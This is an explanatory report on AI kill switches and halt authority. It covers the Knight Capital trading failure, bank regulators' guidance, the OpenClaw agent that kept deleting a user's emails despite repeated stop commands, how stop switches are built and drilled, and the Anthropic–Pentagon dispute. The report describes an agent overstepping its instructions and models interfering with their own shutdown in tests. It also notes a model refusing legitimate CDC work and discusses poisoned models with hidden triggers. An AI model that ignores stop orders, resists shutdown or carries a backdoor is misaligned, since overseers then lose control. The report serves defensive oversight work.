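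When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran the old Power Peg code, which no longer tracked how much of a parent order had been filled, so it kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete. Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring tool did not display limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

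Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. The team tried one common software fix, removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion (that is, sold shares it did not own). It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

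Knight owned the code, the servers and the connection to the market, all of which the user of a hosted model lacks. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt its SMARS router when the router behaved abnormally. Its technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

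The SEC's findings suggest that Knight lacked a rule for when to stop, rather than a named person with authority to halt trading. The agency did not find that an engineer asked to disconnect the router and had to wait for permission. A manager with full authority might also have spent 45 minutes looking for the bug, especially if each repair seemed likely to work. Knight needed an instruction such as "disconnect first if the account passes its limit, and look for the cause afterwards".

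The EU's kill function would not have been enough either, because it cancels unexecuted orders and Knight's losses came from completed trades. Article 15(3) of the same EU regulation fits the case better. It requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A low enough limit would probably have ended the incident within minutes.

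Knight's record also shows how annual reviews can fail. Its compliance department had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

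Tests can cause losses too. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with made-up data. One trading desk was still using the data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added a check of the test data to its checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

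### Guidance for US banks

US banks have no comparable stop rule for AI they buy from a vendor. On 17 April 2026 their three main federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or the bank misuses it.

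The new guidance covers roles and responsibilities, monitoring and vendor products. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) places generative AI and agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions, outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan, but not the refund agent.

The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

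American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially about agents, on their own. The criticism is fair, though a detailed rule for agents written in April 2026 would soon have been out of date. For example, OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, which can halt a customer's agent, did not exist until September.

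Banks can also consult the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's voluntary framework to their industry. The US Treasury released it on 19 February 2026. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a public-private partnership developed it, with more than 100 financial organisations taking part. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes it.

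The framework contains 230 control objectives, or goals for managing an organisation's AI risks. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by consultants who contributed to the framework, explains that the number that apply to a bank depends on how far it has adopted AI. A bank at the first of four stages has 21 objectives, and one at the last has all 230. The second stage is for AI that does not deal with outsiders or handle sensitive data, so the refund agent would put its bank at least at the third stage.

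Under the first objective, GV-1.1.1, organisations should integrate laws, regulations, "contractual obligations, and sector requirements into policies, procedures, and operations" that govern AI. If the bank's contract required the vendor to give notice of model changes, the bank should therefore have somebody who receives the notice and knows which tests to rerun. But the objective does not help the bank get such a clause.

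The framework keeps NIST's subcategories and generally puts three to five control objectives under each, so it very probably has several under MANAGE 2.4, NIST's item on switching systems off. On vendors, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the framework explicitly covers transparency, document exchange, audit rights and incident triggers. An incident trigger is less useful than notice of a change, because a vendor that updates a model and sees nothing wrong has no incident to report.

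Lowenstein Sandler expects bank examiners to ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. The firm advises financial companies on such matters, so it has some interest in their taking the framework seriously. However, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said in June that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were already asking banks about "kill switches", vendors and plans for failures. The sources said the regulators were not yet being prescriptive.

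State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, followed in September, when their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

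The OCC has since partly filled the gap it left in April. OCC (2026) is a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the agency's new term for AI after an executive order published in October. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that standard, the refund agent deserves strict controls.

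The framework directs examiners to consider who monitors an agent, who is accountable for it, and whether the bank can contain a failure while critical business continues. It also covers testing and vendor risk. The OCC presents these points as illustrative and leaves their use to examiners' judgment. An examiner can press a bank on its stop function, but would find it harder to cite a rule the bank had broken.

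### Which stops need the vendor's consent

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals where they felt least prepared. About 72% named either regulatory reporting of AI failures or kill-switch protocols, according to *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026).

The 72% figure combines two answers, and Duffus and May do not report how many people chose each, so kill switches might account for most of it or only a small part. The survey measured how prepared people felt, and staff at a bank that has tested its stop function may feel less confident than staff at one that has never tried. Duffus and May both work for Wolters Kluwer, which benefits if banks think they are unprepared.

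Duffus and May's main argument does not depend on the survey. They point out that banks generally get their AI from other companies, so the vendor often has the power to take a system offline. They argue that naming an owner at the bank achieves little unless the vendor's contract gives that person the power to stop the system.

The bank can stop the refund agent without anyone's consent by revoking its payments credential or by no longer sending requests. An API contract might oblige the bank to keep paying, but it would be very unusual for one to oblige the bank to keep sending requests.

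The argument is stronger for finished software. Suppose a bank buys a card-processing system with a built-in AI fraud detector, and the detector starts blocking every card payment at petrol stations. If the vendor has provided a switch for the detector alone, the bank's named owner can turn it off. Otherwise the owner must either leave the detector on or shut down all card payments, which no sensible person would do. The bank therefore needs to ask for a separate switch before it buys the system.

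Duffus and May are clearly right about a vendor that deals with customers itself. Suppose a debt-collection firm uses its own AI agent to call a bank's customers, and the agent starts threatening them with arrest. The bank owns none of the software, so it can refuse to send the firm more accounts, but its named owner can only phone the firm to get the calls about existing accounts stopped. A contractual right to order a suspension within, say, 15 minutes would make a great difference. Respondents to the Wolters Kluwer survey ranked collections as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of customer harm, about 10 percentage points ahead of credit and underwriting.

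A bank can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its authority to halt a system depends on a vendor by checking whose software performs the harmful action. If the bank's own software issues the payment or sends the letter, the bank can stop it. If the vendor's software does, the bank needs a contract with the vendor and someone there it can reach by phone.

Duffus and May recommend that contracts include the right to be told when the vendor changes the model. They add that legacy software agreements typically lack the terms that would give a named owner authority. The refund agent's bank needs the right to notice as much as the debt collector's does, because neither bank can use an internal stop switch to find out that the vendor plans to replace a model.

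Duffus and May also warn that if managers will not disable a failing system because critical work would stop, "the kill switch exists only on paper". The bank can prepare a fallback without the vendor, but it may be expensive. The agent handles 40 refunds a minute, or 2,400 an hour, so the bank would need 200 clerks to replace it if each could handle 12 an hour. A more realistic fallback would pay small, obvious refunds under fixed rules and queue the rest. The bank should find out beforehand how long customers would wait.

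### Who should hold halt authority

Duffus and May want one named person to be able to take a model offline, because committees tend to stall when speed matters. The recitals to the European Commission's regulation for trading firms, however, call for less dependence on any single person or unit. A bank could address both concerns by naming several people who can each take a model offline on their own.

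Halt authority could go to someone independent of the team that runs the system. A product team that has promised its managers faster refunds has a reason to explain away the first bad signs. The EU regulation addresses this problem by requiring a second monitor who does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge decisions. This is weaker than halt authority, because a firm may give compliance staff only a phone number for the person who has the kill function. Compliance staff also need only a general understanding of the algorithms, so an independent overseer may be willing to stop a system but slow to see that it has gone wrong.

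A senior executive can weigh the cost to the whole business and answer to the regulator afterwards. The SEC's rule requires chief executives to certify the controls each year, which makes them responsible for the controls but does not give them a direct role in stopping trading. At Knight, senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but the orders still continued for about 45 minutes.

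Front-line staff are the quickest to act. The SEC found that Knight's technology personnel needed guidance on when to disconnect, which suggests that such staff should have the authority to stop a system. The same staff made the problem worse while trying to repair the router, but disconnecting it would have required much less understanding of the fault. It is therefore probably safer to instruct front-line staff to stop a system than to fix it.

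The right choice depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Suppose the refund agent is paying $35 refunds to people who are owed nothing, and it takes 20 minutes to reach an executive. The bank will issue 800 more refunds in that time and lose $28,000, much of which it may never recover. If a clerk stops the agent for 20 minutes without good reason, 800 customers wait a little longer, so the bank should let the clerk stop it.

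Switching off the fraud detector, by contrast, could let thieves use stolen cards, so the bank might reasonably want the head of fraud on call, with a deputy who can act if the head does not answer within five minutes. Halting a trading algorithm can also leave a firm holding shares whose price is falling, which is a good reason to involve someone who understands the position.

Restarting an algorithm deserves more caution than stopping it. The EU's trading rules allow software to switch an algorithm off automatically but require a designated person to switch it back on. If a firm wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked, the risk function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. A bank could copy this arrangement for its refund agent. Any trained member of the refund team could revoke the payments credential, but only the head of risk could restore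 it, and only after somebody had found out why the refunds were wrong.

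## Stopping a running agent: how a stop function is built and tested

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported that an AI agent called OpenClaw had kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, takes instructions by chat message and uses a model to carry them out. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

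Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of what followed, in which Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to trash every message older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning the programs running on that computer.

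An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue blames the size of her inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version. Yue believes this process, called compaction, removed her instruction to wait. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

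### Why a typed instruction is not a stop function

Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after three more messages. The software may have held the messages back until the agent finished its task, or the model may have received them and generated more delete commands anyway. Either way, Yue was relying on an already malfunctioning model to respond correctly to a message. A stop function has to act on the software that executes the model's commands, so it works whatever the model generates next.

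OpenClaw's developers changed the software within days. Release 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) added "stop openclaw" and "please stop" to the phrases that the program treats as a stop command, with or without exclamation marks and in several languages. It also added the exact phrase "do not do that". Two of the new phrases are Yue's, although the release notes don't mention her.

A stop phrase that the program itself detects is a real stop function, because it does not depend on the model. It is still fragile, because the phrase must be the whole message. A user who types "please stop deleting my email" would presumably not trigger it. A button would be better, since users would not have to remember the exact phrase.

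### Building the stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while systems that caused informational or economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional arrangement. The 80% figure is rough because two language models classified the incidents, and collections of incidents probably miss many failures that somebody stopped early. The result for agents is encouraging for operators, who can often build the technical means themselves.

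The hypothetical bank with the refund agent could start with a single setting, "refunds allowed", in a small database. The software that executes the model's tool calls would read the setting immediately before every refund. Hemingway (2026) builds a switch of this kind in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*. The agent's program checks the switch before each action, and the agent must not be able to change it. Hemingway also caps the agent at 50 steps, so that it stops even if nobody uses the switch. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so only staff accounts that the agent cannot use should be able to change the bank's setting.

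A stop switch can be slow without anybody noticing. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) describes the delays in a typical one. Copying the new setting to other regions takes one to three seconds. A cache, which stores copies to reduce traffic, may serve the old value for 30 to 60 seconds, and each of the application's servers may check for a new value only once a minute. In the worst case, the agent keeps running for about two minutes after someone presses the button, long enough to issue 80 refunds. A bank can avoid most of this delay by having the database send the change to the servers immediately, or by reading the setting directly from the database before each refund.

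The switch should also make the application refuse new work. Otherwise customers keep opening conversations, and their complaints queue up for the agent to process as soon as it restarts. The application has to refuse scheduled tasks and automatic retries too, because software that retries a failed refund every 30 seconds will keep trying throughout the stop.

Next, the bank revokes the agent's credentials. This takes care because many systems exchange a long-term credential for tokens, which are temporary passes. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, says administrators must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it to stop the agent from getting new tokens. Even then, existing tokens work until they expire unless somebody revokes them separately. If the refund agent's token lasts an hour, refunds could continue for up to an hour after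 an administrator completes all three steps.

NHIMG, a publisher on machine identities, advises ending the agent's live session first and then revoking its tokens and keys. For the refund agent, revoking credentials first is probably safer, because the agent needs the payments credential to move money. A short script could do both within a second, and then the order would hardly matter.

Some refunds will be unfinished when the stop takes effect. The bank can cancel those it has not yet submitted. If it has submitted a refund but received no confirmation, the payment may already have gone through, and sending it again could pay the customer twice. The bank should therefore give every refund a unique reference and use it to check the payments system before resending. A post on the site of ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, explains how administrators can find agent tasks stuck "In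 Progress" and cancel them by hand. Somebody at the bank needs to know where to find the equivalent list for the bank's own agent.

The switch itself can also fail, so the software should stop the agent if it cannot read the setting. Hemingway recommends this too, but the first code example in the post keeps the agent running when the setting is missing. It also keeps the agent running if an administrator types "ON", because the program accepts only "on". These mistakes are easy to make, and a reviewer who checks only that a switch exists will miss them.

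In a safer design, the agent needs regularly renewed permission to run. The bank's control system could issue a permit that expires after 30 seconds, and the agent's software would stop issuing refunds unless it received a new one. ClawForge's *Kill switches for AI assistants* similarly recommends that an agent fall back to a restricted state if it loses contact with its control system for too long. However, a fault in the control system would then halt a working agent. That is acceptable for refunds, because a late refund does little harm, but a hospital might decide differently about an agent that passes on urgent test results.

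The bank needs a second way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the first. Yue had one because she could reach the computer. If staff sign in to the bank's switch and its credential system through the same login service, an outage of that service disables both. The payments department could instead block the agent's account in the payments system, using its own login. tianpan.co suggests writing the expected delay into the instructions, and what to do when it has passed. The bank's instructions might read: "If refunds continue 60 seconds after you use the switch, call payments and ask them to block the account."

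Logs should record who used the switch, when, and what the agent did before and after. The bank will need these logs to find the wrong refunds, so it should keep them where the agent cannot edit them. The fallback that replaces the agent must not have the same fault. If the agent paid wrong refunds because the transaction records were out of date, a rules-based program that uses the same records will pay them too.

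Restarting an agent also needs written rules. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop and none fully specifies when a system may resume. Once the head of risk has approved a restart, the bank could delete or recheck everything in the queue, and run the agent at two refunds a minute for the first hour while a clerk reads each one.

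### Halt time

Halt time runs from the first harmful action to the last. Suppose the refund agent begins paying customers who have no valid claim. The bank's staff take 6 minutes to notice, 9 minutes to reach the person with halt authority and 1 minute to shut the agent down. At 40 refunds a minute, the agent pays 640 wrong refunds in those 16 minutes, worth $22,400 at $35 each.

| Change at the bank | Detect (min) | Reach and decide (min) | Shut down (min) | Wrong refunds |
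| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 9 | 1 | 640 |
| Instant shutdown | 6 | 9 | 0 | 600 |
| Detection twice as fast | 3 | 9 | 1 | 520 |
| A clerk on duty may stop the agent | 6 | 1 | 1 | 320 |
| Both the clerk and faster detection | 3 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

In this case, letting the clerk on duty stop the agent prevents 320 refunds and requires no new software. The best possible improvement to the shutdown itself would prevent only 40, though engineers may be tempted to work on it because it is the part they control.

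Once the clerk has that authority, detection takes 6 of the remaining 8 minutes, and even that may be optimistic. Hemingway repeats another blogger's account of four agents that ran for eleven days while two of them messaged each other in a loop. Every health check was normal, and nobody noticed until someone opened a $47,000 invoice. The story is second-hand, but the failure is plausible because ordinary monitoring checks whether software is running, not whether its work makes sense.

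Software can stop the agent automatically when the warning sign is something it can count. tianpan.co suggests triggers based on the number of actions, the error rate or the cost of a session, with people checking afterwards that the trigger worked. The bank would also do well to make stopping the default, so that the agent stops if nobody answers the phone. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's staff must pause an agent's activity after an alert about dangerous behaviour unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The bank's agent could make 1,200 refunds in that time, so the bank might choose a limit of two minutes.

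tianpan.co goes further and argues that a feature has no kill switch at all if stopping it takes longer than doing the damage. That is too strong for refunds, where the harm builds up gradually and a slow stop still prevents the 641st. It is right for an agent that can delete a customer database with one command. No switch is fast enough for that, and the bank should require a person's approval before the command runs.

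Authority alone does not make people act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man who had fallen. Anyone was allowed to press the stop button, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The bank's clerk will face a much less obvious emergency, so the clerk needs practice in stopping the agent as well as permission to do it.

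### Running a stop drill

tianpan.co recommends a drill every quarter, in which engineers use the switch during a quiet period and time how long the agent takes to fall silent. This is worth doing, but it measures only 1 of the refund agent's 16 minutes. To measure the other 15, the bank must give its staff something to notice.

The bank could open 50 test accounts of its own in its live system and have the drill's organisers send them wrong refunds in the pattern a faulty agent might produce. The clock would start with the first refund and stop with the last. No money would leave the bank. The organisers would need their own way to end the exercise in case the staff never noticed.

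The first drills should be announced and take place during working hours. They will expose embarrassing problems, such as a password that only a former employee knew. Later drills should be unannounced, because staff who know when to expect a fault will be watching for it. Some should take place at night or on a holiday. In others, the organisers should ask the person with halt authority to switch off their phone without telling anyone, to see whether the deputy acts.

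The bank should run most of these drills on the live system. A test copy usually has different credentials, little traffic and no backlog, and its servers may check the switch every five seconds while the live ones check every minute. According to tianpan.co, most teams avoid live drills because the drill could itself cause an incident. A live drill on the refund agent would do little harm, since a ten-minute pause delays about 400 refunds. A bank could test the switch on its fraud detector by turning the detector off for a small share of payments and having the fallback check them.

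After the agent stops, the organisers should check for refunds sent after the shutdown, open conversations, tokens that still work and tasks due to start later. They should check again the next morning, because an overnight task will not show up in the first hour.

The bank should set the pass mark before the test. It might require a halt time under five minutes, no refunds after the shutdown, and an explanation within an hour for every unfinished refund. Otherwise, a manager could easily call a 14-minute stop a success because the agent eventually stopped.

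After a few unannounced drills, staff may mistake a real alarm for another exercise and respond slowly. The bank can reduce this risk by telling staff to treat every alarm as real and by never criticising anybody for a stop that proved unnecessary.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the bank passes all *n* of its drills in a year. If the drills are independent and the stop has probability *p* of failing in each one, the probability of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

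| Drills without a failure | Possible schedule | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Quarterly for one year | 53% |
| 12 | Monthly for one year | 22% |
| 36 | Monthly for three years | 8% |
| 156 | Weekly for three years | About 2% |

A stop that fails about one time in five could therefore still pass every monthly drill for a year, and one that fails half the time could pass every quarterly drill. The true failure rate may be far lower, but twelve drills are too few to show it. To get the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, the bank would need 299 passes in a row.

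These figures also hold only if the drills resemble a real emergency. If only 3 of the 12 took place at night with the named person absent, the bound for those conditions is 63%. Repeating the easiest drill 156 times, with the same engineer every Monday morning, would give the bank a precise result for those conditions but would not show how well the stop works in an emergency.

Changes to the system weaken the inference further, because a test is evidence only about the system as it was that day. tianpan.co describes a switch that took 12 seconds in one quarter and 47 in the next after changes elsewhere in the software. If the bank rebuilt its payments connection after the 24th of 36 monthly drills, only the last 12 tested the present system, and the bound returns to 22%. Staff turnover similarly weakens the evidence about the steps that people carry out. The vendor of a hosted model can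 also change something without the bank's knowledge, so the bank can't tell which old drills still count.

The bank can partly solve this problem by testing each component separately. An automatic test could flip the switch every night on one test account and check that a refund fails. A year of passes would bring the upper bound on the switch's failure rate below 1%, and the bank could repeat the test after every software update. Detection and decision depend on people, who would not tolerate nightly drills, so evidence about them will remain limited. The bank should pay more attention to the recorded times than to the passes, because a deputy slowing from four minutes in March to eleven in September is a warning even if the agent stopped both times.

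### Products that cut an agent off

Several companies now sell agent kill switches. Most work by taking away something the agent needs, usually its credentials or its access to a model. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims unless another source is named.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a stop function called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and quotes the company's claim that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, however, the switch blocks an agent only at model proxies (gateways between agents and models) where the customer has installed it. A companion feature flags suspicious behaviour, but only if the customer has set detection rules, and a person must review the flag before anything happens. MuleSoft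 calls the block instant, but for the refund agent, the wait for a reviewer would matter much more than the speed of the block.

Okta's switch is manual too. Okta says automatic triggers are planned but not yet available, and advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written procedures.

The security company CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. In its announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the company said a defender can "terminate [an agent] where it runs" and stop it from launching again. But EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that the version on sale that day only blocked the agent's access to models through a gateway. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the user's machine "soon"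 but gave no date. A customer who read only the announcement could easily have bought the product for a function it did not yet have.

Civic's *Revocation and Kill Switch* describes four levels of revocation, the first of which blocks a single tool. For example, a user could stop an agent from deleting calendar events but still let it create them. This would suit the refund agent, which could keep answering questions about fees after losing the ability to pay refunds.

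A bank with one agent probably doesn't need any of these products, because it can revoke the payments credential itself. They make more sense for a company with hundreds of agents built by different departments, where the security team may not know who holds which credential. Such a company should still run its own drills and include in them an agent that nobody registered with the product.

The main objection is that a stop does not undo anything. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in remarks that Slashdot reproduces. It may not reverse messages already sent, changes made to systems or transactions begun. How much this matters depends on the action. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered hers. But the bank would have to ask 640 customers to return $35 each,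 and some will have spent it.

Stopping an agent may also fail to stop what it has started elsewhere, as Perez warns. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command was a loop running on the computer itself, it would have kept deleting email even after a product cut off access to the model. Yue's cruder method of ending every process on the machine would have stopped it.

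The opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) concludes, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment means limiting beforehand what an agent can reach. It doesn't replace a switch, because an agent confined to issuing refunds can still issue the wrong ones, but it makes the switch far more likely to work. If the refund agent can only look up transactions and request refunds, it cannot launch a script or create a second agent, so the bank has far fewer places to search after revoking the agent's credential.

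## Claude in Pentagon networks: who could switch off or alter the model

A bank that can stop its own refund agent still cannot prevent the vendor from withdrawing or altering the model the agent runs on. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised the same concern about Claude in March 2026. It formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude off its systems. Anthropic sued, and the court papers describe how a customer can run a commercial model that its developer cannot access.

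The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused this demand on 26 February. The next day Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced that it would designate Anthropic a risk.

### Where Claude ran and who approved a new version

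The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the government mostly did not dispute. Many of the technical facts come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in the outcome, but the government offered no evidence against his account of Anthropic's access and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

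Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's only role in deployment was to hand the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. AIChief reports that Ramasamy described an "air-gapped" system (one cut off from outside networks) managed by a contractor. The cloud provider was apparently Amazon Web Services, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), a short summary of press reports.

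To change a Claude model that is already running, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely, because it cannot patch the model the way a software company patches a program. Before the replacement, the cloud provider and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. The evaluators send the new model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. LLMBase reports that both the government and the cloud provider must approve an update.

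For the customer, this is better than a promise of notice, which civilian agencies have sought through contract terms. The Pentagon cannot miss a change of model, because the new one does not go into use until it has passed the tests. The arrangement gives less protection against changes to the serving software, which the host presumably still maintains. Such a change could slightly alter Claude's outputs without a new version of the model.

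Anthropic also gave up most of its ability to monitor the model. On commercial Claude, its safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The ban on autonomous weapons was therefore a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

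The Pentagon and the companies that hosted Claude had the authority to stop the running model. The Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, blocked access to Claude on 27 February, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to stop. Presumably it could also have cut Claude off that evening, but only by disrupting work that depended on it.

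### The Pentagon's case

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A later government filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, suggested that the company might do this if it felt somebody was crossing its "red lines".

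Michael relied partly on an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to a red line. That would have been a serious weakness in a wartime system, even if nobody at Anthropic could switch off or alter the model.

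Both points have answers. Lin noted that Anthropic did not act to stop the use its executive had questioned, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. LLMBase reports that Anthropic also proposed contract language in March that would have waived any right to veto operational decisions.

The Pentagon soon stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut off a running model. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

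The argument about updates is much better. A military that wants good AI cannot keep the same model for years, and Anthropic trains every replacement. It could train the next Claude to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, and the customer might not find out in time. A model can also refuse legitimate work without any sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest malice. A military unit might not be able to wait for a fix during an operation.

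Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, objects to the operational uncertainty when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). His version of the argument doesn't require bad faith.

At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the vendor's intentions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he told Anthropic's lawyer to forget the concern about a real-time kill switch and said, "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable." He added that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI was changing so fast.

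Katsas was right that removing the vendor's access does not make a model predictable. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but only for the conditions it covers, as with stop drills. If a new model handled 3,000 test complaints without a wrong refund, the bank would have good evidence that its error rate on similar complaints was below about one in 1,000, but would know very little about how it handled complaints in a language the test left out. A poisoned model is even harder to catch, because its trainer could make it misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which the testers would have to guess.

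### Anthropic's case

Anthropic first answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and the evidence for this is strong. Lin found it undisputed that the company lacked access to Claude once a national security system was running it. Her finding covers only those deployments, so it gives no assurance to a bank that uses Claude through Anthropic's own API.

On updates, Anthropic said the customer could test each model before using it. Lin observed that the government's record did not discuss this testing or explain why it would miss hidden biases. That criticism of the record is fair, but it does not show that the tests would catch a poisoned model. Lin also accepted that many defence technology vendors could add unwanted functions to an update undetected if they wanted to.

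Anthropic's best argument was about the remedy. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but argued that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude, it could simply stop buying it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove the model. Since all large language models are opaque, Katsas's concern would apply equally to whichever model replaced Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

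This is a good reason not to single out one company, but it is less reassuring to an operator, who faces the same uncertainty with every vendor.

### Two courts and two laws

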